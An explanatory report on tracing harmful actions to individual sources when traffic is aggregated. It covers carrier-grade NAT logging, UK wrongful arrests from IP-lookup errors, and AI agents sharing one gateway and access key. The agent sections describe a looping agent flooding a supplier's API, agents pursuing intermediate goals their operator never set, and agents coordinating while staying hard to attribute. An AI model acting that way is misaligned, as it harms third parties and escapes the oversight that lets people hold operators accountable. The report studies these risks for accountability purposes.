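# Attributing harmful actions to individual AI agents when their traffic is aggregated

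## What is lost when many users or agents share one address or account?

Attribution means linking an observed action to its source, which may be an internet subscriber, an account, a person, or a single execution of a computer program. It works only if the action carries a mark unique to that source. Aggregation removes that mark, because when many users or programs send their traffic through one address, credential or account, the recipient can see only the shared identity.

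A company may run hundreds of AI agents behind one network address and with one access key. These agents are systems built on an AI model that act through tools such as browsers, code and programming interfaces. If one of them floods a website with requests, the website's records show only the shared address or key, not which agent was responsible. Internet providers similarly put many human customers behind shared addresses when unused addresses ran short in the early 2010s. This section starts with their case because it is simpler.

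### Address, port and time

Every packet of data on the Internet carries the IP addresses of the machines sending and receiving it. In the original design, each connected device had its own address, which is why people still treat an address as a kind of name. Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues argue in *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services* that an IP address is more like a street address. It has to be public so that things can arrive, but it doesn't show how many people live or work there.

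A second number, the port, distinguishes one machine's connections. A web server listens on a fixed port. The visiting device picks a source port for each new connection and releases it afterwards, so the same source port will serve different connections over a day. Identifying one past connection therefore also requires knowing when it took place.

IPv4, the older and still common version of the Internet Protocol, has about 4.3 billion addresses, and the global pool of unallocated ones ran out in February 2011. Network address translation (NAT) stretches the supply by putting several devices behind one public address. *Traditional IP Network Address Translator (Traditional NAT)* (Srisuresh and Egevang, 2001) describes the form relevant here, which translates ports along with addresses. Cloudflare, which delivers web traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, compares NAT to an office building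 with one street address, where someone at the front desk sorts the mail.

### One connection through two translators

Suppose someone at home posts a threat on a website from a laptop. The addresses in this example come from diagrams in *Carrier Grade NAT (CGN) and Crime Attribution Online*, a talk Mounier gave to network engineers in 2017 for Europol, the EU's police agency. The ports and times are made up.

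The laptop has the private address 192.168.1.2, which means something only inside the house, and it opens a connection from port 51000. The home router replaces both numbers with its own outer address and a port of its choosing, and it keeps a note of the pair so that the reply can find its way back. In the older arrangement that outer address is public and the household has it to itself. Under carrier-grade NAT (CGNAT) the outer address is private too, in this case 10.0.12.219, and a device in the provider's network translates a second time, to a public address that many households are using at the same moment. That device keeps a table:

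| Subscriber | Private address and port | Public address and port | Connection open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0.12.219 : 40112 | 81.247.28.219 : 23817 | 14:03:07 to 14:03:52 |
| B | 10.0.12.220 : 40112 | 81.247.28.219 : 23818 | 14:02:40 to 14:04:15 |
| C | 10.0.13.221 : 51544 | 81.247.28.219 : 31002 | 14:03:01 to 14:03:33 |
| D | 10.0.13.222 : 47310 | 81.247.28.219 : 23817 | 14:09:30 to 14:09:58 |

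The website's log records the threat as coming from address 81.247.28.219, port 23817, at 14:03:10. That log doesn't identify the sender, and the provider's records identify subscribers but don't show the threat. The two can be linked because both contain the public address, port and time. These three values match the first row, which the provider's customer records link to subscriber A.

Without the port, the log line cannot be matched to a single subscriber, because A, B and C all had connections open at 14:03:10. In *Issues with IP Address Sharing*, a memo from the body that writes the Internet's technical standards, Ford, Boucadair and colleagues (2011) point out that a provider that also has no record of destinations would have to disclose every subscriber with an active session at the time. A wrong clock can identify the wrong subscriber even when the port is recorded. If the website's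 clock runs six and a half minutes fast, the same log line matches subscriber D, who had nothing to do with the request. Ford and colleagues warn that very small clock errors are enough to make the match ambiguous on a busy CGNAT device. Durand (2011), in *Internet-Facing Server Logging*, therefore recommended port-level logging, in which servers record the source port and a time accurate to the second. Seven years later, O'Reilly (2018) reported in *Approaches to Address the Availability of Information in Criminal Investigations* that servers did not routinely record the port.

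Even perfectly joined records identify only the subscriber, the customer to whom the provider assigned the connection. The record that identifies the laptop is in the home router, and neither the provider's records nor the router's show who was using the laptop.

IPv6, a newer version of the Internet Protocol, has enough addresses for every device, and Ford and colleagues call it the only lasting solution to address sharing. Habib and colleagues are less hopeful that it will make addresses reliable identifiers again. Operating systems change a device's IPv6 address at least daily by default, for privacy, and people who use a virtual private network share IPv6 addresses just as they share IPv4 addresses.

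### One request from an AI agent

Ford and colleagues remark that the particular translation scheme hardly matters for most of these problems, which depend on "the view from the outside". To an outside observer, an AI agent behind a shared gateway looks a lot like a household behind CGNAT.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's API. Suppose a retailer has forty agent runs going, each one execution of the agent on one task, and run 17 is checking a supplier's prices. The retailer is the operator, meaning it deploys the agent and holds the account the agent runs on. A vendor hosts the model and charges for each call.

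Run 17 sends the vendor a model call containing its instructions and what it has read so far. The model returns a request to look up a price. The retailer's software passes the request to a gateway, which attaches the access key that all forty runs share and sends the request to the supplier from the retailer's one public address. The gateway returns the supplier's answer to run 17, which puts some of it into its next model call. Because of a bad stopping condition, this cycle repeats thousands of times an hour.

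The supplier's log shows an address, a key, a time and many lookups. If the retailer configured the gateway to keep a log, that log records which run sent each lookup, and investigators can match it to the supplier's log just as they would a CGNAT table. In its report on the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI describes a comparable arrangement in which each run had its own container but many workloads used the same credential for an internal service.

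The vendor, however, also has a record, which has no counterpart in the household case. Chocron and colleagues assume that a vendor logs the input, output, time, session and account of each call. The vendor sees none of the agent's outside actions, and the supplier sees none of the model calls. The two logs share no port or address, so they can be matched only by the content that passed through both and the approximate time. In principle, this makes the agent case harder than the CGNAT case, where a lookup with complete records only requires finding the right row.

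Agents can still be traced. Chocron and colleagues say that agents are not inherently more anonymous than humans, since they use many of the same networks and accounts and leave many of the same traces. The problem, they say, is that different parties hold those traces. They also concede that ordinary investigation can handle a single incident, and base their argument on the number of incidents they expect.

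### What "who did it?" can mean

With a household there are two answers worth having, the subscriber and the person. An agent has more layers, and they come apart.

| Question | Answer in the example | Where the record lies |
|---|---|---|
| Which platform? | The agent product or model that produced the traffic | Sometimes with the victim, often only as the agent's own description of itself |
| Which vendor account? | The account charged for the model calls | With the vendor |
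| Which operator? | The retailer | In the customer records of the vendor or the network provider |
| Which run? | Run 17 | With the operator, and partly in the vendor's session log |
| Which human instruction? | An employee's order to keep prices up to date | With the operator, if anywhere |

Identifying the platform or account behind an agent does not necessarily identify the person responsible. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home network that a swarm of agents has turned into a source of illegal intrusions. The logs contain an agent that identified itself as a certain build of Claude, which at best reveals the platform. The three authors say it would be naive to infer that Anthropic, which makes Claude, ordered the intrusion. A user is the more likely source, but the name does not lead to one. The operator may also be someone other than the account holder,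 most obviously when someone is using a stolen key. Chocron and colleagues define their task as finding the operator, but their method returns a vendor session and an account, and getting from there to a responsible person takes legal process.

The question in the bottom row may have no answer. Nobody at the retailer told run 17 to flood anyone. Over a long task, an agent can form intermediate goals that its operator never specified, so tracing the harm back to an instruction can lead to one that asked for nothing harmful.

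Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" from "thick" identity. Thin identification ties each action of an AI system to some human principal. Thick identification sorts the AI systems themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can direct penalties at them. They consider the thick problem more urgent, but that ranking depends on their premise that agents will respond to legal penalties. A supplier who only wants compensation from the retailer does not need thick identification. Telling agents apart still matters for thin identification, since otherwise one agent's act may be attributed to another agent's principal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly recommends identifiers fine enough to separate individual instances, because an identifier for the type or model leaves identical agents indistinguishable.

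### The candidate set

When the halves do not join, the records leave only a candidate set: everyone who could have produced the action. If exactly one of the set's N members did it, and nothing in the records makes any member more likely than another, each has probability 1/N. In the table above, N is 3 without the port. Mounier describes a French case from 2016 in which the provider could only narrow an address and a time down to 50 people, so a person picked at random from that group was innocent with probability 49/50.

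The victim usually cannot tell how many users share an address because, as Habib and colleagues note, nothing visible from outside indicates the number. In their sample of Cloudflare's traffic, one address produced requests from more than 7,000 distinct user agents (the strings browsers use to describe themselves), while more than half of the addresses showed only one. The number of users who could have been responsible is in the part of the record that the aggregator holds.

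A second sighting makes it much easier to identify a culprit who shares an address. Suppose a provider has 100,000 subscribers, puts 50 behind each address, and reshuffles them at random. If the culprit turns up twice, behind different addresses, the provider can list both groups of 50. Each of the 49 innocent people in the first group has a 49 in 99,999 chance of being in the second, so the expected number of innocent people in both is 49 × 49 / 99,999, or about 0.02. Real providers do not shuffle at random, and the investigator must already know that the two sightings are of the same person, but the principle holds well enough that Mounier lists this kind of cross-checking among the aims of a Belgian agreement to limit address sharing. It transfers only partly to agents, because a run that lasted ten minutes cannot turn up again next week, as an operator or account can.

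Victims who cannot narrow the set of possible culprits sometimes act against all of it. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, found that Cloudflare's customers throttled CGNAT addresses three times as often as other addresses, even though a smaller share of their traffic was automated on average (7% against 13.1%). The people affected had not chosen to share an address, and most did not know that they did. The supplier in the agent example can likewise revoke the shared key, but this would stop all forty runs, including the thirty-nine that did nothing wrong.

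### Where the comparison breaks

Those thirty-nine runs all belong to the retailer, so N is 40 if we count runs but 1 if we count operators. A victim who only needs somebody to answer for the damage may therefore already know who that is. Ford and colleagues make the same distinction for networks. Problems with NAT in a home or office usually concerned a single legal entity, while large-scale sharing spread them across many. An operator's private gateway is like the home router. A commercial service that sends many operators' agents out through one address is like CGNAT, and the candidates behind that address are unrelated parties.

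With agents, the party holding the missing information may also have a reason to withhold it. An internet provider has no stake in whether A or B made the threat, but an operator who looks up the run in its own gateway log may be producing evidence against itself. Arbel and colleagues expect people who use agents to prefer, other things being equal, that their agents' actions be hard to trace to them. Chocron and colleagues design their method assuming that the operator will not cooperate.

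Copying breaks something more basic. Investigators faced with fifty subscribers go on to interviews and house searches, and these work because people differ. In terms of probability, evidence E changes the starting value of 1/N for candidate i to

P(i | E) = P(E | i) / (P(E | 1) + … + P(E | N)),

which moves away from 1/N only if some candidates were likelier than others to leave that evidence. Forty runs of the same model with the same instructions would all tend to write the same requests in the same style. For exact copies in the same situation the terms are equal and the result is 1/N again, however much behavioural evidence anyone collects. Only a record specific to the run, such as a log entry or an identifier, can separate them. And by the time someone asks, the run may have ended. In the story that Arbel and colleagues tell, some of the agents involved had shut down months before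 the investigators knocked.

The formula also assumes a single culprit. That is reasonable for subscribers behind a CGNAT address, who ordinarily know nothing about one another. But agents can share a memory, divide a task, and act on what another agent found. If one run collects the passwords, a second makes the plan and a third connects, the shares are meaningless because no single run is the culprit.

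Arbel and colleagues use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show when the law should treat two agents as one. Anna takes the blame for whatever either twin does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't restrain Betty, so the law has to tell them apart. If each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, one can willingly take the punishment while the other carries on, so the law should treat them as one agent. To know which case applies to AI agents, an observer has to infer their goals from their behaviour, and two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

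## What went wrong when police traced people through IP addresses?

Police traced people through IP addresses long before AI agents existed, and their failures are fairly well documented. Sometimes the internet provider couldn't identify anyone, or could only name everyone behind the address. Sometimes it named a single household that had nothing to do with the crime. Website owners, who can't look up who is behind an address, have restricted shared addresses, which affects everyone who uses them.

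Address sharing explains the empty results and the collective restrictions, but few of the wrongful arrests. Most of those arrests came from mistyped numbers, misread dates and faulty records.

### Nobody, or everybody

In August 2016 Europol surveyed police and judicial authorities about carrier-grade NAT (CGNAT). According to Mounier, CGNAT affected authorities in every EU member state, and most internet providers could not name a subscriber when given a legal order and an IP address. Investigators dropped some cases and delayed others. In some countries half of all investigations involved a mobile IP address, and in 90% of those the address was behind CGNAT, so roughly 45% of investigations there involved a shared address. The survey is good evidence that the problem was widespread, but Mounier gave no count of the cases lost and Europol wanted providers to limit their use of CGNAT, so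 how much crime went unsolved because of it is only weakly supported.

One of Mounier's cases began with an advertisement for a prohibited AK-47 on natuxo.com, a French-language site for hunting gear. The site's logs pointed to a Swiss mobile operator. Investigators asked the Swiss authorities to identify the subscriber. The authorities replied that they could not do so without a source port, and the investigators closed the case.

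In Germany in 2015, a public prosecutor wanted to identify the members of a chat forum suspected of supporting ISIS. The hosting company had logged their IP addresses without ports, and the access providers used CGNAT, so the prosecutor had to abandon that line of enquiry. In the UK, fraudsters filed bulk claims for overpaid tax through the online portal of the tax authority, HMRC. HMRC had the addresses, but they belonged to mobile networks and led to no suspect.

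In the 2016 case, the French investigators who got 50 names back were looking for whoever had put child abuse material on a cloud storage service. They investigated all 50 people, which delayed the case by several months and, in Mounier's words, "violated" the privacy of 49 innocent people.

In the Swiss, German and French cases, the website or hosting company had not recorded the source port, and nobody could recover it afterwards, however good the access provider's records were. HMRC, by contrast, ran the portal that the fraudsters used and could have logged ports itself, but Mounier does not say whether it did.

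The number of subscribers sharing an address largely determines whether police drop a case when the port is missing or investigate everyone behind the address. The French police were willing to investigate 50 people for a crime against children. Mounier also speaks of hundreds or thousands of subscribers behind one address, and it is hard to imagine any police force investigating that many. This is one reason Belgian providers agreed to put at most 16 users behind each address.

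### One wrong digit

UK authorities must report the mistakes they make when they obtain communications data. This data shows who held an account or made a connection, when and where, but not what anyone said. The Interception of Communications Commissioner's Office (IOCCO) published these errors until 2017, when the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) took over.

The commissioner's report for 2016 included a separate chapter on wrong IP lookups, *IP Address Resolution Errors*, because they were increasing and had led police to arrest the wrong people for extremely serious crimes. A lookup needs an address and a time, and both are easy to get wrong. The time matters because providers with more customers than addresses give an address to the next customer when the last one logs off. It may be written as 201701010100 or as 1.00 1-Jan-17, and not every system notes the time zone.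 But most of the errors happened because someone typed a number incorrectly.

The commissioner praised one victim by name, Nigel Lang, for making his case public. In 2011 Lang was 44, lived in Sheffield and worked with young people who misused drugs. The BBC's *My life was ruined by a typo* recounts that police in Hertfordshire had found an IP address from which someone had shared more than 100 indecent images of children that April. When they asked the internet provider who held the address, they added a digit by mistake. The provider named the account of Lang's partner, Hertfordshire passed the result to South Yorkshire Police, and officers arrested Lang in front of his partner and two-year-old son. Law Gazette reports that his bail terms kept him from living at home or seeing his son unsupervised. He did not know then that a typing error had led to his arrest. He eventually won £60,000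 in compensation, but told the BBC that he was unemployed, had mental health problems and had lost his reputation.

An anonymous case in the oversight report for 2017 looks very much like Lang's, and if it is his, it explains the extra digit. According to IPCO, an officer had run the address, date and time together into one string. IPCO's example, with a fictitious address, is 12.123.345.1519/04/2011@09:09:09. The correct reading is address 12.123.345.15 on 19 April. The application was instead for address 12.123.345.151 on 9 April, with the first digit of the date attached to the address. The result went to another force, and police arrested an innocent person. This happened in 2011, and the authority did not report it to IOCCO at the time, although the rules required it to.

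Similar mistakes appear in IOCCO's *Report of the Interception of Communications Commissioner* for 2016, in IPCO's next two reports, and in its *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*.

| Report for | Mistake | What police did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | One digit changed as data moved between two systems | Arrested two innocent men and seized their devices | IOCCO |
| 2016 | Two dates left in US format | Searched the wrong home | IOCCO |
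| 2016 | Month and year mistyped | Searched a home and arrested the householder | IOCCO |
| 2017 | Address from an account's registration paired with the time of an event eight months later | Visited the wrong household | IPCO |
| 2017 | Provider's time-zone setting wrong by an hour | Searched an innocent person's home and seized devices | IPCO |
| 2018 | Request made in Greenwich Mean Time, not British Summer Time | Searched an innocent family's home | IPCO |
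| 2019 | 2019 selected instead of 2018 in a provider's portal | Arrested an innocent customer | IPCO |

Before police arrested the householder over a mistyped month and year, they had made three requests, two of them accurate. Only the inaccurate one produced a name and address, so they followed it. A few coincidences then seemed to confirm the result, until he explained them in his interview.

The error in the provider's time-zone setting affected more cases than a typing error could. When the provider checked its past answers, it found 19 potential errors across 14 public authorities. Fifteen had made no difference to the investigation, but one had led to the search of an innocent person's home. This type of error is more worrying for AI agents because software that matches a victim's log to an operator's gateway log would not mistype a digit, but it could misattribute request after request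 if one of the clocks were wrong.

Even a short investigation can do a lot of damage. In May 2015 officers arrested Edna Morris, who was 56 and registered disabled, and then her friend and carer Chris Grant. *The Wrong Internet Address* (Gould, 2020) includes her solicitor's account of the day. Officers took her fingerprints, DNA and photograph and put her in a cell. Both were out on bail just after lunchtime, but neither could have unsupervised contact with a child under 16, and Morris had many young nephews and nieces. The National Crime Agency (NCA) later paid £42,500 in damages (Gould, *NCA pay out £42,500 damages after IP address error*).

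### Crossed wires, and a cause that nobody found

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints about UK authorities' use of surveillance powers. In 2025 it decided two cases in which checking the request for typing errors would not have helped.

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *AFG and Others v Chief Constable of Dyfed Powys Police* (2025) concerns a police search of a home in Wales. In May 2016 police found that someone was sharing indecent images of children from an IP address belonging to the internet provider BT. BT linked it to the home of a man the tribunal calls AFG, and lookups of two more IP addresses led to the same home. Officers searched the home on 4 August and took devices from AFG, another resident, SPR, and SPR's girlfriend, FYC. They found nothing, and by 19 August they had told all three they would take no further action. By then AFG's employer knew of the investigation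 and had put him on restricted duties. SPR lost a job offer, and FYC learned that her children could not live with her alone until police cleared her.

The sharing continued, and a fourth, fifth and sixth address all led back to AFG. About eight years earlier, someone had accidentally crossed two wires in a street cabinet, and BT's system had been attributing a neighbour's connection to AFG's home ever since. Six matching results were hardly better than one, because every lookup was affected by the same fault. Repeated matches narrow down the candidates only if each lookup could have gone wrong independently of the others.

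Police found the fault through AFG's own router. They expected it to keep its records for only about 48 hours, so they got a warrant and seized it on 24 January 2017, the day after another download. No device had been using the router at the time of the download, and its IP address was different from the one they were tracing. When they looked up the router's address, BT named the neighbour. BT then briefly cut off service to both homes and found that their connections were crossed. On 30 January police told AFG what had happened and arrested the neighbour, who was later convicted.

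It had taken them just under six months from the first search. The tribunal dismissed the claims more than eight years later, in October 2025. It found that the police had requested the data lawfully, since they could not have foreseen the crossed wires, and that the searches were a matter for the civil courts. IOCCO had already looked into the case and concluded that "errors at source are effectively undetectable until discovered".

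In the Investigatory Powers Tribunal case *NYP v (1) National Crime Agency (2) Greater Manchester Police* (2025), nobody established why the tracing went wrong. Microsoft had reported that a user of its OneDrive storage service uploaded an indecent image of a child at 11:23:34 UTC on "7/12/2017", which meant 12 July because the report used the North American date order. The report reached the NCA through an American child-protection organisation, and the NCA passed it to Greater Manchester Police. BT's internet provider PlusNet identified the customer who had the IP address at the reported time as a man known in the judgment as NYP.

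On 28 February 2018 the police asked who held the OneDrive account. They arrested NYP on 20 April, before they had an answer. The answer came five days later and named another PlusNet customer, who lived nearby and had no known connection with NYP. Police arrested that man too and found nothing incriminating on his devices.

The police then asked Microsoft for the account's login history, which might have settled the matter, but Microsoft kept it for only 90 days and it no longer existed. They also considered whether someone had confused the day and the month, and asked PlusNet when the second man's building had used the address. The building had used it once, briefly, at a time that did not match the upload. BT rechecked its answer and found no error, and Microsoft said it had no reason to doubt its own information. Neither company's record had looked wrong until the police compared the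 two.

Police dropped the case against NYP about twelve weeks after the arrest, which some of his neighbours had watched. Social services had restricted his contact with his grandchildren, and he lived with his daughter for about a year. The tribunal dismissed his claim in June 2025, again leaving the lawfulness of the arrest to other courts. It observed that an earlier request about the account would have given Microsoft more time to reply.

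The investigating officer explained that Microsoft took months to answer and might never have answered, and that NYP might still have been committing offences. The commissioner had described the same pressure in the chapter on IP lookups. Serious errors were relatively more common in child exploitation cases, because authorities were understandably unwilling to leave a child at risk. Police were therefore most likely to act on a single lookup in the cases where a false accusation did the most harm.

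### How often it happened

Graham Smith, who writes about internet law, has kept a running count of the worst consequences. Smith (2014), in *The other side of communications data*, which he last updated in November 2026, counts 89 occasions between 2008 and 2025 on which an error with communications data led to a wrongful arrest or accusation, a search of the wrong home, or something equally serious. His figures for selected years show a peak in 2017:

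| Year | Requests for communications data | Reported errors | Arrests, accusations, searches and similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 504,073 | 595 | 1 |
| 2012 | 570,135 | 979 | 6 |
| 2015 | 761,702 | 1,199 | 17 |
| 2017 | 757,977 | 934 | 21 |
| 2019 | 768,080 | 1,068 | 4 |
| 2021 | 1,071,909 | 1,285 | 1 |

From 2015, the second column counts items of data, and one request can cover several items. The last figure for 2021 excludes three arrests that Smith notes separately.

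At the peak, this works out at one serious consequence for about every 36,000 items. Those items include telephone records as well as IP lookups, and the totals do not separate them, but the rate for IP lookups alone was probably higher. IP lookups are still the biggest risk of a serious error, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024*.

A single case can also affect several people. The Independent reported that in 2017 police interviewed or arrested 19 innocent people in 11 cases, and visited the home or workplace of another 10 people in seven other cases.

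The fall in arrests after 2017 coincided with a national strategy under which a colleague reviews an IP lookup before anyone acts on it, and Smith thinks the strategy may explain the fall. Reported errors did not fall with the arrests, so people evidently still make mistakes, but fewer of those mistakes now lead police to the wrong address. There were 1,730 reported errors in 2024, or 0.50% of 345,567 authorisations, though IPCO attributes part of the recent rise to new guidance about which data the rules cover.

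Of the 1,723 errors that IPCO sorted by type for 2024, 726 involved a wrong identifier, such as a phone number or an IP address, and 470 involved a wrong time or date, together making up 69%. Of the 470 time and date errors, 349 came from the specialist staff who handle police requests to providers, rather than from the investigators who ask for the data.

IPCO investigated nine potentially serious errors that year and decided that none had caused significant harm. But in one case, officers investigating child grooming questioned the occupants of a home unconnected to the case because the IP address they had received was incomplete. The provider had attached a note about this to the data.

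The oversight report for 2025, published in October 2026, lists 346,998 authorisations and four serious errors, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026). Smith's count of arrests and similar consequences was higher in 2025 than in the previous four years, though still well below the peak.

### Errors that never reach the statistics

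All these figures count only mistakes that someone noticed. The mistake in AFG's case was nearly missed. In September 2016 the police closed the first investigation for lack of evidence, without suspecting that the lookup was wrong. If the neighbour had stopped sharing images that summer, the file would have described a suspect whom police could not charge, and the error would not have been counted. Nobody knows how many other closed investigations contain a similar mistake.

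The definition of a serious error also excludes some mistakes, because the commissioner can apply it only to those made by public authorities. A provider's mistake does not qualify, however much harm it does, so BT's crossed wires would not count. Providers were responsible for 360 of the errors reported in 2024. Early that year, one provider's retrieval system also began to return faulty records, which affected every police force to some degree. IPCO checked that nobody had suffered harm, but its role was otherwise limited.

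Even people harmed by a recognised error may not hear about it. The authorities recorded 24 serious errors in 2017 but had notified only eight people, according to the legal journalist Joshua Rozenberg. Lawrence McNamara of the Bingham Centre, a legal research institute, asked IPCO to be clearer about how often errors affected people who never learned of them.

### How much of this was CGNAT's doing?

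Most of the documented wrongful accusations came from errors in lookups and records, not from CGNAT. In the UK cases above where the cause was established, the police or the provider got a digit, date, time zone or wire wrong. The French case arose from subscribers sharing an address, but the police there knew from the start that at least 49 of their 50 suspects were innocent.

A recent intelligence failure may be closer to the problem of shared traffic. Martin (2026), in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*, reports that GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, wrongly connected a small number of people with terrorism. Officers stopped people at ports or airports on five occasions, copied their devices and took their biometrics. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) blamed an internet application that worked in an unusual way, but did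 not name it. Martin suggests that the application may have routed traffic through other users' devices, which could make an innocent person appear to be in contact with a suspect.

CGNAT does make the ordinary mistakes more likely, because a lookup then needs a correct port as well as a correct address and time. If each field is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error among k fields is

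1 − (1 − p)^k,

which for small p is about kp. Going from two fields to three therefore raises the risk by about half.

CGNAT also leaves much less room for error in the recorded time. Suppose a customer keeps an address for 24 hours and the recorded time is an hour off. If the event was equally likely to happen at any point in those 24 hours, the wrong time falls in another customer's period with probability 1/24, or about 4%. A CGNAT device may assign a port for only 45 seconds, so an error of ten seconds misses the right entry with probability 10/45, or 22%, and an error of an hour always misses it. Sometimes the lookup will return nobody, which at least alerts the investigator, but on a busy device it may well return another subscriber.

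### Restricting everyone behind the address

Website owners can block a shared address, or limit how many requests it may send in a given period, without finding out who is using it. Giotsas and Fayed had to identify which addresses were CGNAT before they could show that Cloudflare's customers throttle them three times as often as other addresses.

Web requests don't show whether they came through CGNAT, so the researchers first assembled a set of known examples. They traced routes from more than 9,000 measurement devices on networks worldwide, looking for the private or reserved addresses that CGNAT normally adds to the route. They also searched public records for addresses whose names contained terms such as "cgnat". For comparison, they collected addresses of virtual private networks (VPNs) and proxies, partly by subscribing to the services. This gave them more than 200,000 CGNAT addresses,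 180,000 VPN and proxy addresses, and nearly 900,000 addresses without large-scale sharing.

They then trained a classifier on a 1% sample of web requests. It used the variety of software behind an address, traces of how a device assigned ports, and the number and range of sites that users visited. Variety mattered more than volume, since a single machine scanning the internet can send many similar requests. The classifier correctly classified 98% of the addresses in a test set that shared no address block with the training data. That figure is for networks whose use of CGNAT was visible from outside, and the classifier may do worse on other networks.

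Automated traffic does not explain the extra throttling. It made up 4.8% of requests from the median CGNAT address and 4.7% from the median non-CGNAT address. The average share was lower for CGNAT addresses because some non-CGNAT addresses sent only automated traffic, while most CGNAT addresses stayed below 15%.

Giotsas and Fayed think the extra throttling probably happens because many people share each address. Suppose a website allows 100 requests a minute from one address, and a household normally sends five. One household stays well below the limit, but 50 households sharing an address send 250 requests a minute and exceed it without anyone misbehaving.

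Some of the extra restrictions may still be a response to real abuse. If one household in a thousand is a source of attacks, the chance that a group of 500 households includes at least one is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. The study does not separate these two explanations. Under either one, a single rule can cut off service to hundreds of people. The threefold figure understates how unevenly the burden falls because it counts addresses, not people.

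That burden also differs by region. North America and Europe received most of the large address blocks in the Internet's early decades, so networks that grew later have fewer addresses for more users. Giotsas and Fayed found that African providers rely more heavily on CGNAT and also appear to put more customers behind each address. But scarcity does not fully explain the use of CGNAT, because many of the networks where they detected it had more addresses than users.

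## Which records single out one subscriber behind a shared address?

Website owners restrict a whole shared address because they cannot tell its users apart, but the internet provider can if it keeps suitable records. The provider can log every connection, log only which block of ports each subscriber received, or assign ports by a fixed rule and work out the subscriber from the port number. These methods help little unless the attacked server also recorded the source port, which servers rarely do.

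### Logging every connection

The simplest method is to save the translation table. Whenever a subscriber opens a connection, the CGNAT device picks a free public port and writes a log entry. *Common Requirements for Carrier-Grade NATs (CGNs)* (Perreault, Yamagata and colleagues, 2013) states that the entry would have to contain the transport protocol, a subscriber identifier (usually the private address), the public address, the public port and the time. The memo is RFC 6888, in the numbered series that carries the standards of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The entry needs the protocol because TCP and UDP, the two usual ways of carrying data over the Internet, number their ports separately, so port 20,000 can belong to one subscriber on TCP and to another on UDP at the same moment.

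The matching entry gives only a private address. Shane Kerr pointed out, in a mailing-list message quoted in Lear's *Europol Communication on Carrier-Grade NAT* (2017), that the translation device may have no access to the customer database. The provider therefore has to store both the translation records and the customer records and match them.

The drawback of logging each connection is the volume of data. In *Deterministic Address Mapping to Reduce Logging in Carrier-Grade NAT Deployments* (RFC 7422), Donley, Grundemann and colleagues (2014) measured log entries of about 150 bytes in the lab. Several US operators had reported about 33,000 connections per household per day. At that rate, each subscriber generates roughly 5 MB of logs a day, or 150 MB a month. A provider with a million subscribers would collect 150 terabytes a month, or 1.8 petabytes a year, though compression commonly shrinks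 that to a half or a third. Searching so much data also delays responses to the police, and a group of operators and public safety officials asked for a less burdensome method.

The actual log volume may be several times higher than the figure in RFC 7422. *Port Management to Reduce Logging in Large-Scale NATs* (Tsou, Li and colleagues, 2016) cites a test in which 20,000 subscribers generated 42.5 terabytes of logs in 60 days. That is about 35 MB per subscriber per day, seven times the RFC's figure.

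### Logging blocks of ports

Tsou and colleagues propose assigning ports to subscribers in blocks. When a subscriber sends a first packet, the device reserves a block, say ports 2001 to 2300, and writes one log entry. Later connections use ports from that block and add nothing to the log. A subscriber who runs out gets another block, say 3501 to 3800, and a second log entry. Once a whole block has been idle for long enough, the device takes it back and can give it to someone else. To answer a request, the provider looks up which subscriber held the block containing the port at the time in question.

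In the same test, logging by block produced 40.6 gigabytes instead of 42.5 terabytes, about a thousandth as much.

Allocating ports in blocks leaves many of them unused. A subscriber who uses ten ports out of 300 keeps the other 290 from everyone else, which is awkward because CGNAT is meant to stretch a scarce supply. Blocks also make ports easier to guess, which gives an attacker a better chance of breaking into someone's connection. Perreault and colleagues want a scheme to use ports fully, keep logs small and make ports hard to guess, but they accept that a device will trade one of these aims against another.

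One way to make ports harder to guess is to scatter each subscriber's ports by a pseudorandom rule. Tsou and colleagues are wary of this because it can make the logs less reliable in cases where a mistake could lead someone to lose their freedom or even their life. Their worry seems reasonable, given the wrongful arrests in Britain over a wrong digit or time zone.

### Computing the subscriber from the port

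Donley and colleagues go further and fix the allocation in advance, so that ordinary connections need no log at all. There are 65,536 port numbers. The device sets aside the first 1,024, which have reserved uses, and divides the remaining 64,512 among the subscribers behind the address. With 16 subscribers, each gets 4,032 ports. If the device hands them out in order, the subscriber who used port p is number

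s = ⌊(p − 1,024) / 4,032⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For port 20,000, the division gives 18,976 / 4,032 ≈ 4.7, which rounds down to 4, so the port belongs to the fifth subscriber, whose range is 17,152 to 21,183.

The example in RFC 7422 uses the same 16 shares but gives only 14 of them to subscribers. The other two form an overflow pool, ports 57,472 to 65,535, for anyone who needs more than 4,032 connections at once. When subscriber 2 does, the device lends out ten blocks of 100 ports from the pool and logs each one. The provider can then trace a complaint about port 2001 to subscriber 1 by arithmetic alone, but must check the log for port 58,204. Without the pool, there would be nothing to log, but heavy users would be limited to 4,032 connections at once. *CGNAT growing pains* (Lewis, 2025) shows operators still discussing this kind of compromise and describes devices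 that reserve a block for each subscriber and log only the extra blocks they assign.

The provider must still keep a dated record of the settings: the address ranges, the overflow pool size, the allocation order and the reserved ports. If it applied last month's settings to this month's complaint, the formula would still give a definite answer, but that answer could be the wrong household every time. The provider whose time-zone setting was an hour out made the same kind of repeated mistake.

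If a provider allocates ports by a fixed rule, an outsider who works out the ranges can tell which connections came from the same subscriber, or aim an attack at that subscriber. Donley and colleagues answer that people with their own public address are just as exposed. A provider can also allocate ports by a cryptographic rule, as long as it keeps the key needed to reverse the calculation later.

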